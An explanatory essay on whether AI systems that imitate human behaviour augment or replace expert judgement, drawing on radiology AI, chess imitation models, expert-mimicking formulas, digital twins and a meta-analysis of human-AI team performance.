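# Whether AI systems that mimic human behaviour can be trusted to augment rather than replace human judgement

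## The question and the ideas it needs

Many AI systems learned from human writing and choices, and they answer like a person. Experts from judges to doctors increasingly rely on AI as a professional tool, according to *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda for studying AI with the methods of the social sciences. Augmenting someone's judgement means helping that person decide better, while replacing it means deciding for them. An outsider often cannot tell which is happening, because a system that mimics people can supply a finished opinion, with reasons, that its user would otherwise have had to work out.

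Suppose a radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, opens a scan of a patient's abdomen alongside a draft report from an AI system that has processed the same images. The draft describes a mass in the liver, gives reasons to think it is benign, notes the evidence against that, and recommends another scan in six months rather than a biopsy (removing a little tissue for laboratory testing). It reads like the work of a careful colleague. She looks through the images, finds nothing in the draft to object to, changes a word and signs it. If the mass turns out to be malignant, she will be accountable for the report.

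Products roughly like this exist. Aidoc's investigational system, First Read, interprets medical images directly and drafts a full radiology report, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

The signature shows who is responsible for the recommendation, but not who judged. The paperwork doesn't show whether she weighed the draft against what she saw and agreed with it, for reasons she could give if asked, or would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily.

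Economists distinguish between having the formal right to make a decision and actually determining its outcome. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) applies this distinction to machines. In its mathematical model, a person has formal authority over every decision but limited attention, and the more kinds of case she monitors, the worse she judges each one. She does best to concentrate on the cases where her judgement is most valuable and let the machine's output determine the rest, even some that her input would have improved. The paper describes the machine as having "real authority" in those cases. The person in the model is neither lazy nor deceived, so a doctor may have good reasons to hand over decisions. The model does not show how often real doctors do so.

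### Language models and AI agents

The system in the example would probably contain a language model, or a similar model that takes in images as well as text. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it on text rather than writing rules into it. During pre-training, the model predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous quantity of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to make the right continuation more probable. *The persona selection model*, a short explainer from Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, compares the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine".

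The comparison is fair, but predicting text well takes much more than knowing common phrases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how multiplication works. Another of its examples is a story about a woman who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. He hesitates, then writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, a model plausibly needs some representation of what the man wants and what the woman does not know. Most text is by or about people, so a model that learns to continue text well also learns to imitate people.

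To turn a language model into an assistant, developers lay the text out as a dialogue and have the model fill in the assistant's half. They then adjust the model so that the assistant's answers suit them better, a stage called post-training. One widespread method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding outputs that fit human preferences and penalising those that do not. Typically, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then tune the language model until the second model scores its answers highly.

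People shape the system in two ways. It learns ways of talking and reasoning from their writing, and developers use their ratings to select the ones that people like to receive. A rating records that somebody approved of an answer, which doesn't establish that the answer was true. For mathematics and programming, post-training can instead reward answers that pass an automatic check, which doesn't depend on raters' preferences.

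Anthropic regards human-like behaviour in AI assistants as the default outcome of such training, though it says it also trains Claude to be warm and conversational. Marks and colleagues report that Claude, answering a question about why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and that a Claude model running a vending business promised a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blazer and red tie. Developers would seem to have little reason to train a model to say it would wear a blazer. On their account, the user is talking to a character that the model assembled from the people and fictional figures in its training text and that post-training then refined. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is, and longer post-training may make assistants less human-like.

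The machine described so far only produces text, but an AI agent also acts. Developers connect a model to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or the controls of a computer, and to software that lets it plan a step, carry it out, take in the result and go on. The user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent pursues it with much less supervision. In the liver case, an agent might book the six-month scan and write to the family doctor. A draft report has no effect until the radiologist signs it, but an agent may act without anyone's approval unless someone builds in that step.

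### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal and colleagues divide a decision into prediction and judgement. They define prediction as using information one has to produce information one does not have. For example, one can use past weather to forecast tomorrow's, and labelled images to label a new one. They claim that the recent advances in AI are all advances in prediction, which has become cheap. The decision-maker must still work out how good or bad each possible outcome would be, which Agrawal and colleagues call judgement.

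Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, put this formally. Someone must choose an action *x*. How well it turns out depends also on a state of the world *θ* that she does not know, and *u*(*x*, *θ*) is the payoff of that action in that state. A prediction *s* tells her how probable each state is. With a finite list of states, she should choose the *x* that makes this sum largest:

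Σ P(*θ* | *s*) · *u*(*x*, *θ*), added up over all states *θ*.

Prediction supplies the probabilities P. Standard decision theory assumes the payoffs *u* are already known, but Agrawal and colleagues say a person has to think them through for each action and state, which takes time and effort.

A rain forecast shows the two parts separately. Suppose two people both believe a forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain. One is walking to a job interview in her only suit, and the other is walking to the swimming pool. For both, carrying an umbrella is a nuisance worth −2 whether or not it rains, and staying dry without one is worth 0. They differ in how much they would mind getting soaked.

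| | Carry the umbrella | Leave it, and it rains | Leave it: average payoff at 30% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the interview | −2 | −20 | 0.3 × −20 = −6 | Carry it |
| To the pool | −2 | −5 | 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 | Leave it |

Each should carry the umbrella if the chance of rain exceeds the nuisance of carrying it divided by the harm of a soaking. That threshold is 2/20, or 10%, for the interview and 2/5, or 40%, for the pool. The forecast falls between the two, so the same prediction rightly leads to different choices. The forecast doesn't include how much a soaking would harm each person.

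If the forecast were certain, though, both would carry an umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones, and their difference would no longer show. Agrawal and colleagues make the same point with a bank that checks card payments. The bank refuses a payment it knows is fraudulent and approves one it knows is honest. It has to work out how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief only if it is unsure which it is dealing with.

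In their 2018 model, better prediction makes the ability to spot opportunities less valuable and the ability to spot drawbacks more valuable. A person with poor information mostly plays safe, so further thought changes her choice only if it reveals a hidden advantage in the risky option. Once predictions are good, she takes the risky option more often, so further thought matters when it reveals a hidden drawback.

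Agrawal and colleagues use radiology as one of their examples. They imagine a machine reporting that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone must still decide whether to do a biopsy. That decision depends on six payoffs, one for each combination of the two actions and three states, and the image contains none of them. A frail patient for whom a biopsy is dangerous and a healthy one who cannot bear the doubt could have identical scans. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist is the right person to set those payoffs or whether that should happen later in the process.

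In 2018 the economists called judgement uniquely human because no machine could determine the payoffs, but they already saw how that might change. Each time a person overrules the machine, that choice becomes data, and with enough of it the machine can learn to predict what the person would have done. They expected this to be slow where cases are rare, where privacy restricts access to the data, or where workers do not want to train their replacement. Language models avoid some of these obstacles because their training text already contains many explanations of what people would choose and why. Given the liver case, a language model can produce a recommendation and a view of what ought to matter to the patient. The distinction between prediction and judgement therefore no longer marks the limit of what machines can produce, though a decision still needs both. Even an accurate estimate of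 what this patient would want is, in the economists' terms, a prediction.

Their definition also leaves out the judgement needed to interpret evidence. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) themselves widen it in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, which distinguishes "payoff judgment", knowing which action suits a given state, from "opportunity judgment", noticing that something could be started or improved. But reading the scan still counts as prediction on this scheme. Radiologists would find that odd, because they have to decide whether a faint shadow is tissue or a fault in the image, which earlier scan makes the right comparison, and how much weight to give the patient's vague account of her pain. Competent doctors differ over such things before considering payoffs, and even writing "pneumonia not excluded" is a choice about how to treat ambiguous evidence.

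From here on, judgement means deciding what to do under uncertainty, which includes weighing evidence, choosing among defensible methods and saying what matters. Prediction keeps its narrow meaning of estimating something unknown, such as whether a patient has a disease. This wider sense of judgement is harder to put into a formula, but it fits the opening case, where the draft already contained several decisions about interpretation when the radiologist came to the question of the biopsy.

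### Person alone, AI alone, person with AI

Judging how an AI system affects decisions requires a comparison. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements, again using diagnosis as the example. The doctor has her training, her experience and what she notices in the room, such as the patient looking tired. The AI's output draws on textbooks and on patterns in many past records. In the first arrangement, the doctor decides from her own information. In the second, the AI decides from its own. In the third, the doctor sees the AI's output and combines it with what she knows, in whatever way she can. Missed disease and false alarms count equally in all three, so one can ask which arrangement does the least harm on average.

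A doctor with the AI may do better or worse than either alone, because people do not combine information perfectly. If she did, she could never do worse than either, since she could always disregard whichever source added nothing. Her results depend partly on how much she trusts the system and how much she actually relies on it, which can differ. The comparison also requires a right answer to score against. A biopsy can provide one for the liver mass, but there is no such test for how much risk a patient ought to accept.

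The opening case is nominally one of a person working with AI. If the radiologist would have signed anything, though, it is closer to AI working alone.

By late 2026, AI working alone was no longer hypothetical. In September the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for a system that sorts mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, if the system classifies an examination as clearly normal, the report can go out without a radiologist reading the images. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls this the first regulatory clearance in the world for AI that closes a breast-screening case. European programmes read every mammogram twice, and Vara says about 97% turn out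 normal, so the system could affect a large amount of reading. Vara says such a system works "in place of a radiologist rather than alongside one". It also points to an earlier system, IDx-DR, which has checked eyes for diabetic damage on its own for years.

General-purpose systems have improved just as fast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) documents that between 2023 and 2026 the leading systems passed the recorded level of human experts on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software-engineering tests and structured diagnostic reasoning. They often went from well below expert level to matching or exceeding it in only a year or two. Margondai and colleagues also list fields where people kept a lead, such as long projects that require high reliability, but much of that evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and they describe the lead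 as shrinking.

When machines were plainly worse than doctors, keeping a doctor in charge didn't reduce accuracy and hardly needed defending. Where an AI alone does as well as a doctor, keeping the doctor involved is justified only if she adds something the AI lacks or her involvement matters for some reason other than accuracy. Some economists think the aim of matching human performance is itself the danger, because it steers the technology towards replacing people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) dispute this view in *The Turing Transformation*.

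## Three ways a machine can be like a person

The economists' dispute concerns machines that do a job as well as people do, but people also call machines human-like for other reasons. A machine has likeness of performance if it does a human task about as well as people do. It has likeness of manner if it presents itself as a person does, with a name, a voice, warmth or first-person speech. It has likeness of choice if it decides or answers as people would, including making the same mistakes. Having one of these likenesses does not guarantee the others. The draft report on the liver mass might be as accurate as a radiologist's without reading like a colleague's or recommending what this particular radiologist would have recommended.

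Chess shows that a machine can perform at a person's level without making the same choices. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has no persona and plays far better than any human. Chess websites therefore weaken it, usually by limiting how many moves ahead it searches, so that ordinary players stand a chance. A suitably weakened Stockfish wins about as often as a club player. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested whether it also makes a club player's moves. They limited Stockfish to 15 different depths and gave it positions from human games on the free site Lichess. Its choice matched the person's move only 33% to 41% of the time. The versions that searched deepest were best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players, so weakening the program had not made it play more like them.

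McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, a neural network trained to predict the move a person made rather than the best move. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. These versions matched 46% to 53% of human moves, and each did best on players close to the level it was trained on. Maia was also better at predicting large mistakes than Leela, a strong program that had learned by playing against itself. Searching ahead, which makes chess programs strong, made Maia's predictions worse. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that Maia's moves also show most of the human biases it examined, such as a preference for captures and checks.

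The latest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original on the same positions. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used the same network design to build Maia-3 and to strengthen Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in tournaments. The design can therefore produce either a superhuman player or a good imitator of mediocre players, depending on how it is trained.

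A machine can have a human manner without skill or human-like choices. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created ELIZA, a program that searched typed sentences for patterns and used a script to reply in the style of a psychotherapist. It did not understand the conversation, but many of its first users believed they were talking to a real person, according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018).

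Manner also covers more than a name and a friendly tone. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-like cues into perceptual ones such as a face, linguistic ones such as "I" and "maybe", behavioural ones such as pursuing a goal unprompted, and cognitive ones such as apparent reflection or doubt. According to the paper, a system's output can suggest deliberation that never took place. The liver report's paragraph of evidence against its own conclusion is a cognitive cue, whatever process produced it, and could affect how much the radiologist trusts the rest of the report.

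Choice and performance are harder to separate completely. A program that made the same moves as weak players would also lose as often as they do. But many questions have no better or worse answers, such as whether someone would spend or save a pay rise. On these questions, a machine can choose as people do without there being any performance to compare.

### The imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence that he called the imitation game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart. The machine does well if judges often get it wrong.

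The imitation game mainly tests likeness of manner, or whether a machine sounds like a plausible person. Judges can ask about anything, so they could identify a machine that knew nothing or one that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly. A machine can pass without being right or deciding as any particular person would.

Language models now do very well at short versions of the game. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes an online game with over 1.5 million players, in which people who had chatted briefly with an AI identified it as one only 62% of the time. It also describes an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which judges took GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, for a human in 54% of conversations. Jones and Bergen later ran the game with a person and a machine side by side. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) reports that the newer GPT-4.5, when given a suitable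 persona, convinced judges more often than the person did.

That last result is odd, because a perfect imitation of a person should score only 50%. A machine that scores higher presumably fits the judges' idea of a person better than a real person does. It has been optimised for the judges, and brief chats give them little chance to find its weaknesses.

### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

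Psychologists were building models with likeness of choice long before language models existed. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against these diagnoses.

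For each psychologist he fitted a formula that multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. When he compared ratings and formulas with the diagnoses, 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they came from. When he fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than the psychologist.

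Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they agree better. The typical formula reached 0.31, slightly above the typical psychologist's 0.28.

It seems strange that a copy could beat its original at all. Goldberg's explanation was that experts are unreliable. They get tired, bored or distracted, and they rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas the formula always gives the same answer to the same scores. It keeps the expert's policy and drops the inconsistency. He used an equation that sets out the trade-off:

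expert's accuracy = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and *G* is how closely the expert's formula agrees with that sum. Their product is the accuracy of the expert's formula. *R*ₛ is how closely the expert follows her formula. The rest of the equation covers what she gets right that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores mean something only in combination, and *C* measures how good she is at that. For the typical psychologist, straying from the formula lowered accuracy by about 0.07, and this insight raised it by less than 0.05.

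Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, which cancels out most individual lapses. If the formula works by removing inconsistency, a formula fitted to this average should have little left to improve. It scored 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the average.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, recounts a similar result he published in 1971. An admissions committee's ratings of applicants for graduate study in psychology had a correlation of only 0.19 with teachers' later ratings of the same students. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings reached 0.25.

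If a formula modelled on experts works because it captures their policy, their weights should beat arbitrary ones. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this by using random weights, keeping only the direction in which each score should count. On Goldberg's patients the random formulas averaged 0.30, almost the same as the formulas modelled on the psychologists, and on the admissions data they averaged 0.39. The weights copied from the experts therefore had no special advantage. Much of the benefit came from combining the scores consistently, and the part of the experts' policy that mattered was knowing which scores to use and in which direction each should count.

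Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored particular features of the tissue and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature scores did. The formula still depended on the doctors' examination of the tissue, though not on their overall ratings. Systems that interpret images directly now do some of that examination.

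Goldberg acknowledged another limit of copying, which is that the formulas will contain any misconception about a score that all the experts share. A formula designed using the true diagnoses reached 0.44 on his patients, far above the typical copy.

### Simulated players and respondents

A language model is trained on the writing of millions of people, so researchers usually compare it with a population rather than one expert. *AI Behavioral Science* suggests making this comparison with the games that economists use to study people. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything.

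*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports how four families of model played these games. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game. All the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would in the ultimatum game. GPT nevertheless passed a behavioural version of the Turing test in every game.

It could pass because of how the test keeps score. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, set out the rule. Draw one answer at random from the model and one from a person, and count a win for the model if its answer is the commoner of the two among people. If *p* is the share of people who give an answer and *q* is the share of the model's answers that match it, the chance of a win is:

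*W* = Σ *q*ₖ · *p*ₗ, added up over all pairs of answers *k* and *l* for which *p*ₖ > *p*ₗ.

Suppose people are each given $100, and 40% of them give away $50, 35% give nothing and 25% give $30. A model that always gives $50 wins whenever the person drawn gave a less common amount, which is 60% of the time. A model that reproduced the whole population exactly would win only 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 33% of the time. The test therefore scores a model that repeats the most common answer higher than one that behaves more like people.

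Saxena and colleagues therefore also measured how well the spread of the models' answers matched real people's. They used a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households to choose among seven ways they might adjust their spending if their earnings unexpectedly rose or fell by 10%. The researchers gave each of eight language models the age, sex, income and other details of 1,000 real respondents and asked it to answer for them. They scored the mismatch with a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Treating all seven answers as equally likely scored 0.66. Six of the models did worse, scoring 1.22 to 2.47, because they concentrated on too few answers.

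The same thing happened with real job applicants, who had chosen between an ordinary office job at a call centre and a more flexible one at a different wage. As the wage gap changed, people's choices shifted gradually from one job to the other, since some will give up a lot of pay to work from home and others hardly any. The language models' choices switched abruptly, as though everyone would give up the same amount.

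Not all AI systems are this narrow. Saxena and colleagues also tested decision models, a newer kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The best of these matched the spread of human answers more closely than language models did in all three settings (the survey, the games and the job choices), though in the games they were worse at finding the typical answer.

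Stronger language models have not closed the gap either. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares 20 models on behavioural-science tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall. But even for the best model on each task, the distance from the distribution of human answers was on average 4.6 times the floor estimated by resampling those answers. On the benchmark's economics contest, the leading general models got 95.6% right, while models tuned to predict human behaviour did notably worse, so training a model to choose as people do does not also make it skilled.

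A model that acts like a person in a one-off game may not do so when the game will be repeated, either. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who can return some of it. According to *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), language models opened one-off trust games much as people do, but only Claude in its default mode also did this when the game was to be repeated.

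### Copies of one person

To stand in for the radiologist, a system would have to recommend what she would, even if most radiologists would recommend something else. Several companies sell "digital twins", language models given information about a real person and meant to answer as that person would. In one early study, researchers interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later.

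Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins more broadly. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where 100% means exact agreement, the twins scored 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for the same language model with no information about the person and 62.9% for random answers. The correlation between twins and their humans averaged 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

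On questions with a right answer, the twins also tended to show perfect knowledge where the people they mimicked did not. They reproduced people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had learned the published result from its training text without having the bias itself.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score highly without capturing what is distinctive about the person. On most questions, people's answers are close to the average, so a prediction near the average is seldom far wrong. Ahn and colleagues predicted each question's average answer for everyone, which was more accurate than the language model's individual predictions in all four datasets they examined.

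In one of these datasets, the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which lets researchers separate lasting differences from passing ones. About 61% of the variation around the average persisted. Most of this lasting variation was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation. The person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the model did not have, recovered 58%. Further training on human answers widened the spread of one model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the predictions then captured even less about individuals.

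Most of these twins used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that the kind of information a twin is given matters, and work on chess supports this. The chess program Maia imitates players of a given level. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work that tuned Maia to one player. This raised the share of moves it matched by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. A more recent method needs only about 20. Both methods learned from the player's own decisions on the same task, rather than from a description of the player. Radiologists sign thousands of reports, so they may be easier to copy than people who have only filled in a questionnaire.

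### What a copy can replace

How closely a machine must copy people depends on its use. A researcher who wants only a population's average answer does not need each simulated respondent to match a real one. Even then, the results need checking. For groups that are hard to survey, *AI Behavioral Science* recommends that researchers treat simulated answers as hypotheses and test them on whatever small human sample they can get.

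A model that copies an expert can stand in for her verdict, and even improve on it, in conditions like those Goldberg studied. Every patient was described by the same 11 scores, and the psychologists' departures from their usual policy were mostly lapses. The copy is less useful when a case depends on something the scores leave out, or when the expert has good reason to depart from her policy.

Suppose the radiologist reads a new study showing that liver masses like this one are malignant more often than she thought, and she starts recommending biopsies where she used to recommend another scan. A copy fitted to her earlier reports will still recommend the scan. Her first few biopsy recommendations will also look just like the inconsistency that Goldberg's formulas removed, because a record of decisions does not show whether a departure was a lapse or a change of mind. Someone can refit the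 copy, but only after she has made enough of the new decisions herself.

Given the new study and her past reports, a language model could predict that she would probably be persuaded, and it might well be right. But this would be a prediction about her, in the sense used earlier. If she has not yet considered the study, she has no new opinion for the copy to report, and she might find a flaw in the study that the prediction did not allow for.

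Jia, Sharma and colleagues come close to testing this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). They built simulated respondents from the answers that members of a long-running Dutch survey panel gave before 2023, then compared the simulated answers with those the same people gave later. The simulations helped to reproduce the overall distribution of answers, especially on matters tied to stable attributes and values, but were limited at predicting individuals' answers. This is only weak evidence about changes of mind, since simulations also miss much of what stays the same about a person.

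## What counts as augmenting judgement and what counts as replacing it

Amin and colleagues derive four regimes from their three arrangements (a person alone, an AI alone, and a person with AI). The AI augments a person if she decides better with it than without it, and impairs her if she decides worse. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either does alone. Automation means that the AI decides alone, which is the most accurate choice when the AI alone makes the fewest errors.

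These regimes can overlap. Suppose three clinics count their errors per 100 scans under each arrangement (the numbers are invented).

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone clinic | 20 | 25 | 14 | Augmentation and complementarity |
| Liver clinic | 20 | 8 | 12 | Augmentation, but automation would be more accurate |
| Chest clinic | 20 | 30 | 24 | Impairment |

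In the liver clinic, the AI has cut the doctor's errors from 20 to 12, but the clinic would make only 8 if it sent out the AI's answers unread. Suppose every scan needs a yes or a no, and the doctor and the AI are both wrong about the same 4 scans. She is wrong about 16 others and the AI is wrong about 4 others, so they disagree about 20. She accepts the AI's answer on 10 of these and overrules it on the other 10, wrongly in 7 of them. If she had always known which of them to believe, she would have made only the 4 errors they share. Complementarity was therefore possible, but she missed it because she overruled the AI too often when it was right.

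The chest clinic's doctor would do better without the AI. In Amin and colleagues' model, this can happen when someone counts the same evidence twice, once in their own opinion and again in the AI's.

### Two tests

Under the outcome test, an AI augments judgement if people make better decisions with it than without it, as measured by their error rates. The doctors in the bone and liver clinics made better decisions with AI, but the doctor in the chest clinic did not. The test works only where there is a right answer to score decisions against.

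The outcome test does not cover who made the decision. The authorship test is whether the person's own reasons settle the decision, so that a different person might have decided differently. The word "might" matters because competent doctors will all agree about an easy scan, even if each of them judged it. If the radiologist would have signed the opposite draft just as readily, her own reasons did not settle what the report recommended.

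A doctor may have an excellent reason to let an AI decide, namely that it is right more often than she is. But that reason has nothing to do with this patient's liver, and it supports whatever the system recommends. It led her to sign for another scan, and it would have led her to sign for a biopsy if the system had recommended one.

### Three hard cases

A hypothetical clerk in a benefits office approves every decision the AI makes. On his own he got 20 claims in 100 wrong. The AI gets 8 wrong, so the office now does too. He passes the outcome test with a better score than the doctor in the liver clinic, who sometimes overruled her AI. He fails the authorship test, because anyone else who approved everything would have produced the same decisions. This is automation, though it would look like augmentation from the error rates alone. The clerk also can't achieve complementarity, because someone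 who never overrules the AI can't be more accurate than it is.

A doctor might instead read the scan first and write down that the mass looks benign and the patient should have another scan in six months. She then opens the AI's draft, finds the same recommendation and signs it. Her approval may look the same as the clerk's in the clinic's records, but she passes the authorship test because she had already decided for her own reasons before she saw the draft.

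The AI changed nothing in this case, but she may still pass the outcome test, because it applies to a way of working over many patients, including those where she and the AI disagree. Sometimes she will find a shadow mentioned in the draft that she had missed, look again and change her mind. Her reasons are still her own, just as they would be if a colleague had pointed it out. But if she never changes her mind, she keeps authorship of every decision and gains nothing from the AI.

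The hardest of these cases is a manager who tells an AI agent to cut her department's travel costs by 10% and leaves the rest to it. The agent cancels the trips on which junior staff would have met clients and keeps the senior staff's expensive flights. The manager decided that costs should fall and by how much, but not who should bear the cut. A manager who cared far more about training junior staff could have given the same instruction and received the same plan. Whether "the decision" was hers therefore depends on which decision is meant.

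Managers have always delegated like this to human assistants, and the assistant's judgement then replaces the manager's on whatever the instruction leaves open. This is harmless when the only open choice is between two similar flights. The outcome test doesn't help much with the travel plan either. The agent hit the 10% target, but whether its plan is better than the one she would have made depends on how much the junior staff's trips matter. Nobody told the agent how much they matter, and nobody scored the result.

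A person can pass one test and fail the other, because a good answer can come from anywhere and a person's own reasons can be bad. A stubborn and incompetent doctor, for example, can still pass the authorship test. Which test matters more depends on the question. If the question is whether a mass is malignant, the patient presumably cares mostly about getting the right answer. If it is how much risk to accept for the sake of certainty, there may be no right answer to score, so it matters more whose reasons decide, and quite possibly those should be the patient's rather than the doctor's. To augment its user's judgement, an AI has to improve her decisions while her own reasons still help settle them. If it improves outcomes but her reasons settle nothing, it is a good replacement for her judgement.

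### What 106 experiments found

Researchers have mostly measured outcomes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Because many experiments included several conditions, they yielded 370 effect sizes (measured differences between arrangements).

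The experiments used different scores, such as accuracy, error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* ≈ (team's average score − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average, and *g* includes a small correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

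Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, the experiments resembled the liver clinic. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that results showing such gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

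Results also varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored for accuracy, human-AI teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Teams outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people with the AI got 69%. When the task was to identify birds, people got 81% right alone and the AI again got 73%, but together they got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis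 for deciding whether to overrule it. This is a hypothesis, since the meta-analysis did not test what caused the difference.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose among set options or gave a number, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, teams did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to the routine parts of creative work, which people can leave to a machine. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer.

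Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images for which it estimated that its confidence would be higher than a person's, and passed the rest to people. This arrangement got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone, so it easily passes the outcome test. But the AI chose which images to keep, and no person judged them.

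A referee of an earlier version, whose comments appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected to judging teams by average performance at all. The referee argued that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work because they worry about rare, serious errors. In the liver clinic, suppose 2 of the AI's 8 errors are missed cancers, the doctor catches both, and the 12 errors she and the AI make together are all false alarms. If a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, the AI alone does 26 units of harm (2 × 10 + 6) and the doctor with the AI does 12. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that weight errors by the harm they cause. Researchers would still have to measure whether people do catch the worst errors, since an average doesn't reveal it.

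### Newer systems

The AI in those experiments mostly offered a label or a number, and in 65 of the 370 comparisons researchers simulated its output. The experiments therefore can't show how often today's AI is better than people alone, or what happens when a user can question it and ask it to reconsider. Teams did best when people alone were better than the AI alone. That was the case in 121 of the comparisons, and the share would probably be smaller now.

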